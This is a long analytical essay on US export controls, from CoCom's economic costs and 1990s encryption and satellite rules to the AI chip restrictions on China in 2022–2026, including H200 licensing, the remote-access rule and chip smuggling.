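In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a study for the National Academies, the economist William Finan calculated that the controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales to other Western and friendly countries accounted for $5.9 billion, and lost sales to communist countries for only $1.4 billion. The rest came from paperwork, refused licences, reduced research and lost profits.

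The United States lost so many sales to friendly countries because its rules went further than CoCom's. A French company that wanted to resell an American product needed permission from Washington as well as Paris. Of 170 American companies that answered a survey for the panel, 52 percent said they had lost sales in the previous year mainly because of the controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer a foreign supplier. Few independent foreign companies applied for American permission to resell, so American exporters lost business to a rule that didn't reliably control resellers.

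Finan considered his estimate conservative because it left out long-term losses, such as customers who never returned. But lost sales can overstate the harm to an economy, since some of the workers and money would have been used elsewhere. He also added lost profits to lost sales, which counts the profits twice. His figure is better evidence of where the costs fell than of their exact size.

Pentagon officials rejected the study. Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's trade security policy, said its recommendations "would unwind what is a very effective program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). The Pentagon had published its own estimate in 1985, based on 79 important exports to the Soviet bloc, most of which the government had refused to license. It calculated that these goods would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, and that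 NATO would have had to spend about as much to respond. But it had not checked whether the Soviet Union obtained the goods elsewhere or could have used them.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon counted the benefits of refusing advanced goods to the Soviet bloc, while most of Finan's costs came from licensing trade among friendly countries. The National Academies panel wanted to keep the controls on the Soviet bloc and remove much of the licensing among friendly countries. Ninety percent of American licence applications were for exports to non-communist countries, and only about 13 percent were for very sensitive goods. An American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

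### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. In July 1996, 33 countries, including Russia, founded its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members but does not include China.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. Unlike in CoCom, no member can veto another's exports. Governments tell one another about certain sales they have refused, and a government that approves a sensitive sale another recently refused is supposed to report that too. By then, a company in the refusing country may already have lost the order. The arrangement also has no named target country, so members can disagree about which buyers are dangerous.

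Changes to the lists require consensus, so any member can still block them. This became a serious weakness after Russia invaded Ukraine, another member, in February 2022. Russia kept its seat, and the United States and more than 30 other countries restricted exports to it under their own laws. Governments also began to control new technologies without waiting for Wassenaar. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted chip-making tools under national rules. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology, and eased exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. A year later the European Union added similar goods to its common list, although Wassenaar had not formally agreed to control them.

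These coalitions can update their lists without Russia's consent, but they have no more power over sellers outside the group than CoCom had. Western chips, many of them bought through dealers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey, have continued to turn up in Russian missiles and drones.

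## Encryption and satellites: controls the United States applied largely alone

CoCom's members worked from a common list, but in the 1990s the United States controlled two commercial technologies, encryption and communications satellites, more strictly than most of its allies did. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For part of the decade, American law classed both technologies as munitions, alongside guns and missiles.

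### Why encryption counted as a munition

After World War II, governments and armies were almost the only buyers of good encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted as few foreigners as possible to have it. In her *Statement for the Record* (1999), the NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, reminded Congress that American codebreakers had learned in advance of Japan's plan to attack Midway Island in 1942.

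*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the controls worked. An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each sale, had to name the final customer and could wait months for an answer. Officials could refuse a munitions licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere, but for dual-use goods they had to consider whether a foreign seller would fill the order. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports, but their account of the rules is not in dispute.

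The government had first tried to control encryption research. In the 1970s academics began publishing work on encryption, and the NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency. Because the government could not restrict the research, it used export law to restrict encryption products instead.

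Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by its strength. This didn't work well, because a bank transferring a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as the military's.

### Forty bits and fifty-six bits

An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, about 1.1 trillion, and 2⁵⁶ possible 56-bit keys, about 72,000 trillion, which is 65,536 times as many. If the encryption method has no other flaw, an attacker has to try keys one by one and will, on average, find the right one halfway through.

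In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a software company, to give quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Public contests later showed how fast both limits were becoming obsolete:

| Date | Key | Who broke it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | A Berkeley student with 250 workstations | 3.6 hours |
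| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers who pooled thousands of computers over the internet | 96 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, with a special machine that cost less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and about 100,000 volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

William Crowell, McNamara's predecessor at the NSA, told a House subcommittee in his *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell* (1997) that the Berkeley workstations would need 41 years to break a 56-bit key. His arithmetic was right, since the workstations tried 100 billion keys an hour and would need 360,000 hours to try half of the 72,000 trillion possible keys. But an attacker could use more computers, as the volunteers did three months later.

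Crowell's main point was that police could not rely on guessing longer keys, because the same workstations would need 13 trillion times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key. He wanted companies to adopt "key recovery", in which someone keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority.

### The controls loosen

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published a study of encryption policy on 30 May 1996. Its committee, chaired by a former deputy secretary of state, thought that widespread use of encryption was inevitable and on balance good for the country. It recommended gradually relaxing export controls, without abolishing them, and allowing exports of the government's own 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) reported that the committee also wanted more research money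 and laws against using encryption to commit crimes.

The Clinton administration was unenthusiastic, and in July Vice President Al Gore made easier exports conditional on industry's acceptance of spare keys held by third parties, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*. The president moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The rules that followed in December let companies export 56-bit products without such key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop products that had it, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. This exception was to last two years. Foreign customers had little reason to want a product that the American government could unlock, and some foreign governments and companies told those customers that all American encryption had a back door.

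Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted what those customers could buy instead. They searched the web, trade magazines and mailing lists, and added what they found to an earlier database:

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign makers and distributors | 474 | 512 |

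Britain made 139 of the 805 products and Germany 104. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, typically with keys of 112 bits or more. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

Some of these companies owed their business to the American export rules. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish-British company, sold a program that got around the export limit by routing traffic from the 40-bit versions of American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption.

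Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey. The survey counted products, not users, and Crowell had already told Congress that encryption was widely available but not widely used. That distinction mattered less for an army or a terrorist group, which needed only one good product, than for the many people who used whatever encryption came with their software, which was usually American.

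By 1999 Congress was considering bills to remove most of the controls, but the administration acted before Congress did. Under a rule of 14 January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single government review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says the government kept the reviews, required companies to report sales, and still required licenses to sell strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

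### Bernstein and source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for both the program and a paper explaining the mathematics, and he sued in 1995.

The case concerned source code, the form of a program that people write and read before a computer translates it into machine instructions. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protected it. It held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publication because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline once a case went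 to the president and allowed no appeal to a court. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do, not what it expressed, but the majority answered that expression does not lose its protection because it has a practical function.

The rules also let anyone export encryption source code in a book but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's press had exploited this inconsistency by printing the code of Pretty Good Privacy, a strong email encryption program, in a typeface that computers could easily scan.

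The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then changed the rules. A district judge ruled against him in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 2000, another appeals court held in a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands. Both appeals courts relied on the fact that people read source code, so it is uncertain whether their reasoning would cover an open-weight AI model, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read.

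### FREAK

The export rules left a weakness in the web that lasted 15 years after the government relaxed them. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two use an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s programmers added deliberately weak "export-grade" methods so that American software could work with the versions sold abroad, and many never removed them.

The export-grade methods used RSA keys of 512 bits or fewer. An attacker can break an RSA key by factoring the number it contains into two primes, which is much faster than trying every key. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that by 2015 most specialists thought the weak methods were harmless, because they believed few servers offered them and modern browsers would not request them.

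Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA found that many servers still offered the weak methods, and that an attacker could exploit them even though browsers did not ask for them. In the FREAK attack, someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a weak key, which many browsers accepted because of a programming error. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic. Many servers used the same weak key until they restarted, so breaking it once exposed many connections.

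Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that the researchers broke the key for the NSA's website for about $100. They could insert false content into the site, but they gained no access to the agency's network. An attacker had to intercept traffic between the browser and the website, which made the attack more useful to governments than to ordinary criminals. Nobody has shown that anyone used it to cause harm before companies fixed the software.

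The controls had made the web less secure for Americans too, though the programmers who left the weak methods in place share the blame. Many companies gave everyone weak encryption because they did not want to maintain two versions of every product or tell foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Diffie and Landau think that by the 1990s officials valued this effect at home at least as much as the one abroad.

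### Two crashes and the Cox Report

The satellite controls followed two failed launches. American satellites had flown on Chinese rockets since 1990 because the launches were cheap. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another, carrying a Space Systems/Loral satellite, crashed into a hillside near the launch site at Xichang and killed people in a nearby village. Insurers wanted an independent explanation before they would cover more launches. American engineers helped the Chinese find out what had gone wrong, and Loral sent China a report without first getting permission from the US government.

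A rocket that puts satellites into orbit has much in common with a missile that carries warheads. A House committee under the Republican Christopher Cox concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China know-how that could make its missiles more reliable. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million. Scholars at Stanford criticised the public version of the Cox Report, released in May 1999, for careless and exaggerated treatment of Chinese espionage and missile programmes.

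In October 1998, while the committee was still working on its report, Congress ordered commercial satellites back onto the munitions list. President Clinton had removed them two years earlier. From March 1999, satellites and their parts were subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under these rules, a foreign manufacturer that used even one listed American part needed the US government's permission to export the finished satellite, and could not expect to get it for a launch in China.

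### European satellites without American parts

The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without ITAR parts. The first of these "ITAR-free" satellites flew on a Chinese rocket in 2005, and at least five more followed by 2012. One belonged to Eutelsat, a Paris company whose only reason to buy Chinese launches was to save money.

It was hard to replace every American part in a satellite. In 2013 the State Department said that the American company Aeroflex had supplied controlled electronics that ended up in supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million, and Thales Alenia Space stopped offering its ITAR-free satellites.

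American manufacturers blamed ITAR for lost business, but the figures depend on what one counts. According to a much-quoted estimate, the American share of the world satellite market fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. An industry figure for exports alone shows a fall from 73 percent in 1995 to about 25 percent in 2005, but that period begins four years before the law changed. Customers worldwide ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so each order moved the American share by five points. European companies had also merged into stronger competitors, and demand for satellites had collapsed after the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. This is better evidence of lost business than the market shares, but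 the companies had an interest in reporting a high number.

China's space programme advanced throughout. No Long March rocket failed between October 1996 and August 2009. China put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. In 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria. The Nigerian satellite failed after 18 months, which suggests that China still had trouble making reliable satellites, the technology that American firms were no longer selling it. If the crash investigations had improved China's rockets, they had done so before Congress tightened the law.

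In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites could be taken off the munitions list without harming national security. In January 2013 Congress gave the president the power to remove them, and the new rules for complete satellites took effect in November 2014. But Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there, so the United States ended up with roughly the control it had wanted in 1998, with less harm to its trade with Europe.

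### Copying a program and building a satellite

Anyone with an internet connection could copy a strong encryption program at almost no cost. Once a copy had left the country, a licence requirement restricted only people who chose to obey it. The mathematics was public, and hundreds of small companies wrote their own versions. The controls could not keep encryption from a determined user and mainly affected what companies built into popular products.

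A satellite takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and only a few companies outside the United States could make one. The controls were therefore effective at first, and China had to wait about six years for the first satellite designed to avoid them. But a few foreign suppliers were enough to give customers a choice, and the controls gave those companies a reason to stop buying American parts. If France had applied the same rules, China would have had to rely on its own satellites for longer.

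### The value of delay

The intelligence agencies responded to the argument that encryption would spread anyway. McNamara told Congress that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted in 1999, and that "immediate decontrol" would speed up the use of encryption by hostile governments, terrorists and drug traffickers. She added that intelligence is worthless if it arrives too late, so encryption could do harm even if it only slowed the NSA down. The agency also learned from pre-export reviews what companies were selling and to whom. In December 1998 the Wassenaar countries had agreed to control strong encryption, which she took as proof that other governments shared the concern, although many of them enforced the agreement loosely.

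Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, accept much of this. They call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption. Even weak encryption would have been a problem for the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages are worth recording.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence justified the controls, because most of what the NSA learned in those years remains secret. It is also unclear how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was awkward to set up, websites had to pay for the certificates that proved their identity, and most users did not ask for it. Firefox users did not load more than half of their web pages over encrypted connections until early 2017, 17 years after the government relaxed the rules.

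## Controls on AI chips since 2022

Even fewer companies can make an advanced AI chip today than could build a communications satellite in the 1990s. These chips do the enormous number of multiplications needed to train and run a model. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the best of them to China, and it has worked with allies to keep the machines that make them from China.

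### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Its main competitors, AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American. All of them rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their most advanced designs. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Lithography uses light to print circuits on silicon, and EUV light can print finer patterns than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of older machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory.

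American law can reach TSMC and ASML because both use American technology, but Washington also wanted their governments' help. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. In 2023 the Dutch extended their controls to ASML's more advanced DUV machines, and Japan restricted 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. China could buy French satellites instead of American ones, but it has no alternative source of EUV machines.

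The controls on older equipment are weaker. China already owns many DUV machines, and Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling and servicing them.

### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. BIS has said they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

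The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, in China. The H800 was otherwise about as fast as an H100. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model it released in December 2024.

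In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using connection speed to decide which chips need an export licence. Under the revised rule a chip needs one if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and some chips above 1,600 also need one if their performance is high enough relative to their area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. It was much slower than an H100 at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them. The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 also needed a licence, then reversed the decision in July.

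In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment to the controls. According to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), these rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to export chips above the 4,800 line to any country, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Close allies would have received broad exemptions, most other countries would have faced caps on their total computing power, and China would have remained cut off. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. In May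 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse such sales. The H200 has more memory than an H100 and processes data just as fast, so its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

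The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, lets BIS judge applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed those limits. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

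Commerce officials showed the proposed conditions to Nvidia in early 2026, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes this to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. It is unclear whether the department adopted any changes the Chinese companies suggested. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these conditions were meant to protect the United States from the Chinese buyers.

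Licensed sales differed greatly from actual deliveries. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the licensing figures, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. The other numbers below come from Reuters reporting in Financial Express (2026).

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
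| The Commerce Department approved, same period | 879,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China | about 600,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained | about 10,000 |

By May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had not received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Beijing caused much of the delay by restricting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips.

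The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either the count is wrong or Nvidia sold most of these chips in another period or to other buyers.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why or for how long.

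Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under Biden, criticised the approvals because more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together had approval for 272,000. Being on that list does not prove that a company would use the chips for military work. However, Reuters also reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist, so the conditions evidently did not stop every buyer they were meant to exclude.

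### Rented computing power

A company can train a model on chips it rents. In October 2023 BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether the rule covered data centres that rented computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

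The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign capacity would provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The institute expected that share to reach about a third by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips providing another 7 percent. If both sources disappeared and nothing replaced them, China would lose about 40 percent of its expected computing power. An American advantage of ten to one would then become about seventeen to one.

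BIS tried to close the rental route on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. The total can come from one data centre or several linked ones. The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre already has, if the owner starts renting them to these customers. Data centres that were already renting chips to them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

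The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies a TPP of around 36,000 each, the level of the Blackwell generation.

This is enough for a university or an ordinary business, but not much for a company training a leading model. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had nearly three times as much processing power. Training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 H800s could complete in about five months. A laboratory below the threshold could therefore still train a model like the best Chinese one of 2024, but would struggle to keep up with the models of 2026.

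The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there likely to be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, does not count towards the data-centre threshold if the company files a notice with BIS. BIS formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, replacing a worldwide licensing system with one aimed at particular customers and routes.

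BIS may have exceeded its legal powers. It now says its 2023 rule always prohibited renting out advanced chips to Chinese companies, despite its earlier advice about computing services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to let it control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it was not yet law when BIS acted. A data-centre company challenging the rule in court could use these facts.

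### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Export controls on chips have produced a smuggling trade, as CoCom's controls on computers did. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In another case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

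Chinese laboratories may also have used Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on social media in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on them. His post is weak evidence, though American officials have made a similar claim about DeepSeek. If he is right, the chips could have been smuggled or rented, and only checking the companies' computing records would show which.

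The US government's slow response to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, suggests enforcement has been a problem. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion in Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. BIS added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, only in November 2026, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore unit "erroneous".

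McGuire said that even this step would have little effect. BIS had left out a footnote it normally uses to extend a blacklisting to foreign-made goods containing American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, so the omission would matter only for weaker chips.

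The United States needs help from foreign governments to find out who is using the chips. Malaysia will make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, and will tell them not to serve the seven companies. BIS has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, as Stan reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The Battle Act put similar pressure on CoCom's members. Malaysia and Singapore have profitable data-centre industries to protect, so they will probably cooperate more readily if they can still serve other customers.

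### How much less compute China has

Chinese companies want far more American chips than they can get. The licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, which is strong evidence of demand because Chinese buyers would have had to pay for them. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have also said that a shortage of compute is one of the main limits on their models, and have blamed the export controls. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying controlled American chips would be "huge, really huge". Anthropic, which collected these statements, notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to influence American policy. The executives may also have a motive, since a chip shortage gives them an excuse for falling behind.

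Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces far less computing power than Nvidia. An analysis of the two companies' product plans put Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's share could halve even if its output grew, for example if its output rose by half while Nvidia's tripled. The figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, as well as Google and Amazon in the United States.

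Two estimates of the total gap differ, but both put the United States far ahead. 80,000 Hours puts the present American advantage at roughly sixteen to one. Anthropic cites a study that expects about eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls. Since tighter controls should make the gap larger, the two estimates must cover different dates or count different chips. The rented chips probably cause some of the confusion because they are outside China but serve Chinese companies.

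Chinese models still trail American ones by only months. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months over almost the whole period of the controls. Anthropic attributes China's progress to talented researchers, smuggled and rented chips, and copying American models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Another possible explanation is that followers need less compute because they do not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

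The shortage probably has more effect on how many people can use Chinese models and what they can use them for. A laboratory can train one competitive model by using most of its chips, but then it has few left to serve customers or run new experiments. An army or intelligence service might face the same limit if it wanted to run many copies at once, although a government can put its own needs first.

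### Would selling chips slow China's chip industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to learn to use Huawei's, and their purchases pay for Huawei's next generation. Nvidia's strongest protection against competitors is CUDA, the software that most developers use to program its chips. Kessler made a related argument for the administration, saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is close to Paul Triolo's view that the controls have made China more self-sufficient and less cooperative.

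Anthropic replies that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Its Made in China 2025 plan and its state fund for the chip industry were years old when the controls began. China is also expanding its production of ordinary chips, which American rules restrict much less. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports that the chipmaker SMIC increased its monthly capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026.

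The controls did not create Beijing's policy, but they probably increased demand for Huawei's chips. Before the controls, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips. That changed when Nvidia stopped being a reliable supplier. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA for most of their training.

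The H200 episode weakens Nvidia's case. Washington allowed the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing kept many of them out to protect its own industry. More generous American licences therefore could not make China dependent on Nvidia unless Beijing accepted that dependence. Triolo might answer that the controls made Beijing this cautious. Rapid changes in American policy, such as the reversal over the H20, would also make any buyer cautious.

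McGuire and Anthropic both think the controls work and need better enforcement. Saif Khan, another former Biden official, holds a similar position but focuses on manufacturing. In research for Georgetown University in 2019, he argued that the United States and its allies should control chip-making equipment to keep China dependent on imported chips. He has since opposed selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The equipment controls are easier to defend than the chip controls because they make it harder for Huawei to meet the extra demand. Even an analyst quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

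Anthropic and Nvidia would each profit from the policy it recommends. A shortage of chips makes it harder for Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors to serve customers. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue from China and other restricted countries before the October 2023 rule. Its licensed sales in the latest quarter were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its total revenue, so it can afford to lose them while demand elsewhere is this strong. It has more to lose if Chinese chips become good enough to compete with its own in other countries.

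### China's response

In December 2024, China retaliated against the chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, after its broader export controls had helped force Washington to back down in a tariff dispute.

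The day after BIS issued the remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient but still had "many options", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Much depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

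A further step may have come in December. *China-Risiko* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reported that American agencies had warned companies about six new Chinese decrees, including one that could let China challenge foreign rights to chip designs. The article does not show that China wrote the decrees in response to the chip rule.

So far the controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. This counts against the strongest version of Triolo's argument, but the controls could make Beijing less willing to let foreigners inspect its data centres, since inspectors might learn where the chips came from.

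### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Several events in 2027 should help show which side is closer to the truth:

| Evidence | If the controls hold China back | If they mainly speed up Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing output | Stays near the forecast 2 percent | Rises well above it, using Chinese memory |
| DeepSeek's V5 on Huawei chips | Arrives late or trails further behind | Arrives on time with the usual lag |
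| Chinese models after existing rentals need a licence in February | Fall further behind | Keep pace, increasingly on Chinese chips |
| Chinese companies free to buy American chips | Buy as many as they can | Buy mostly Chinese chips |

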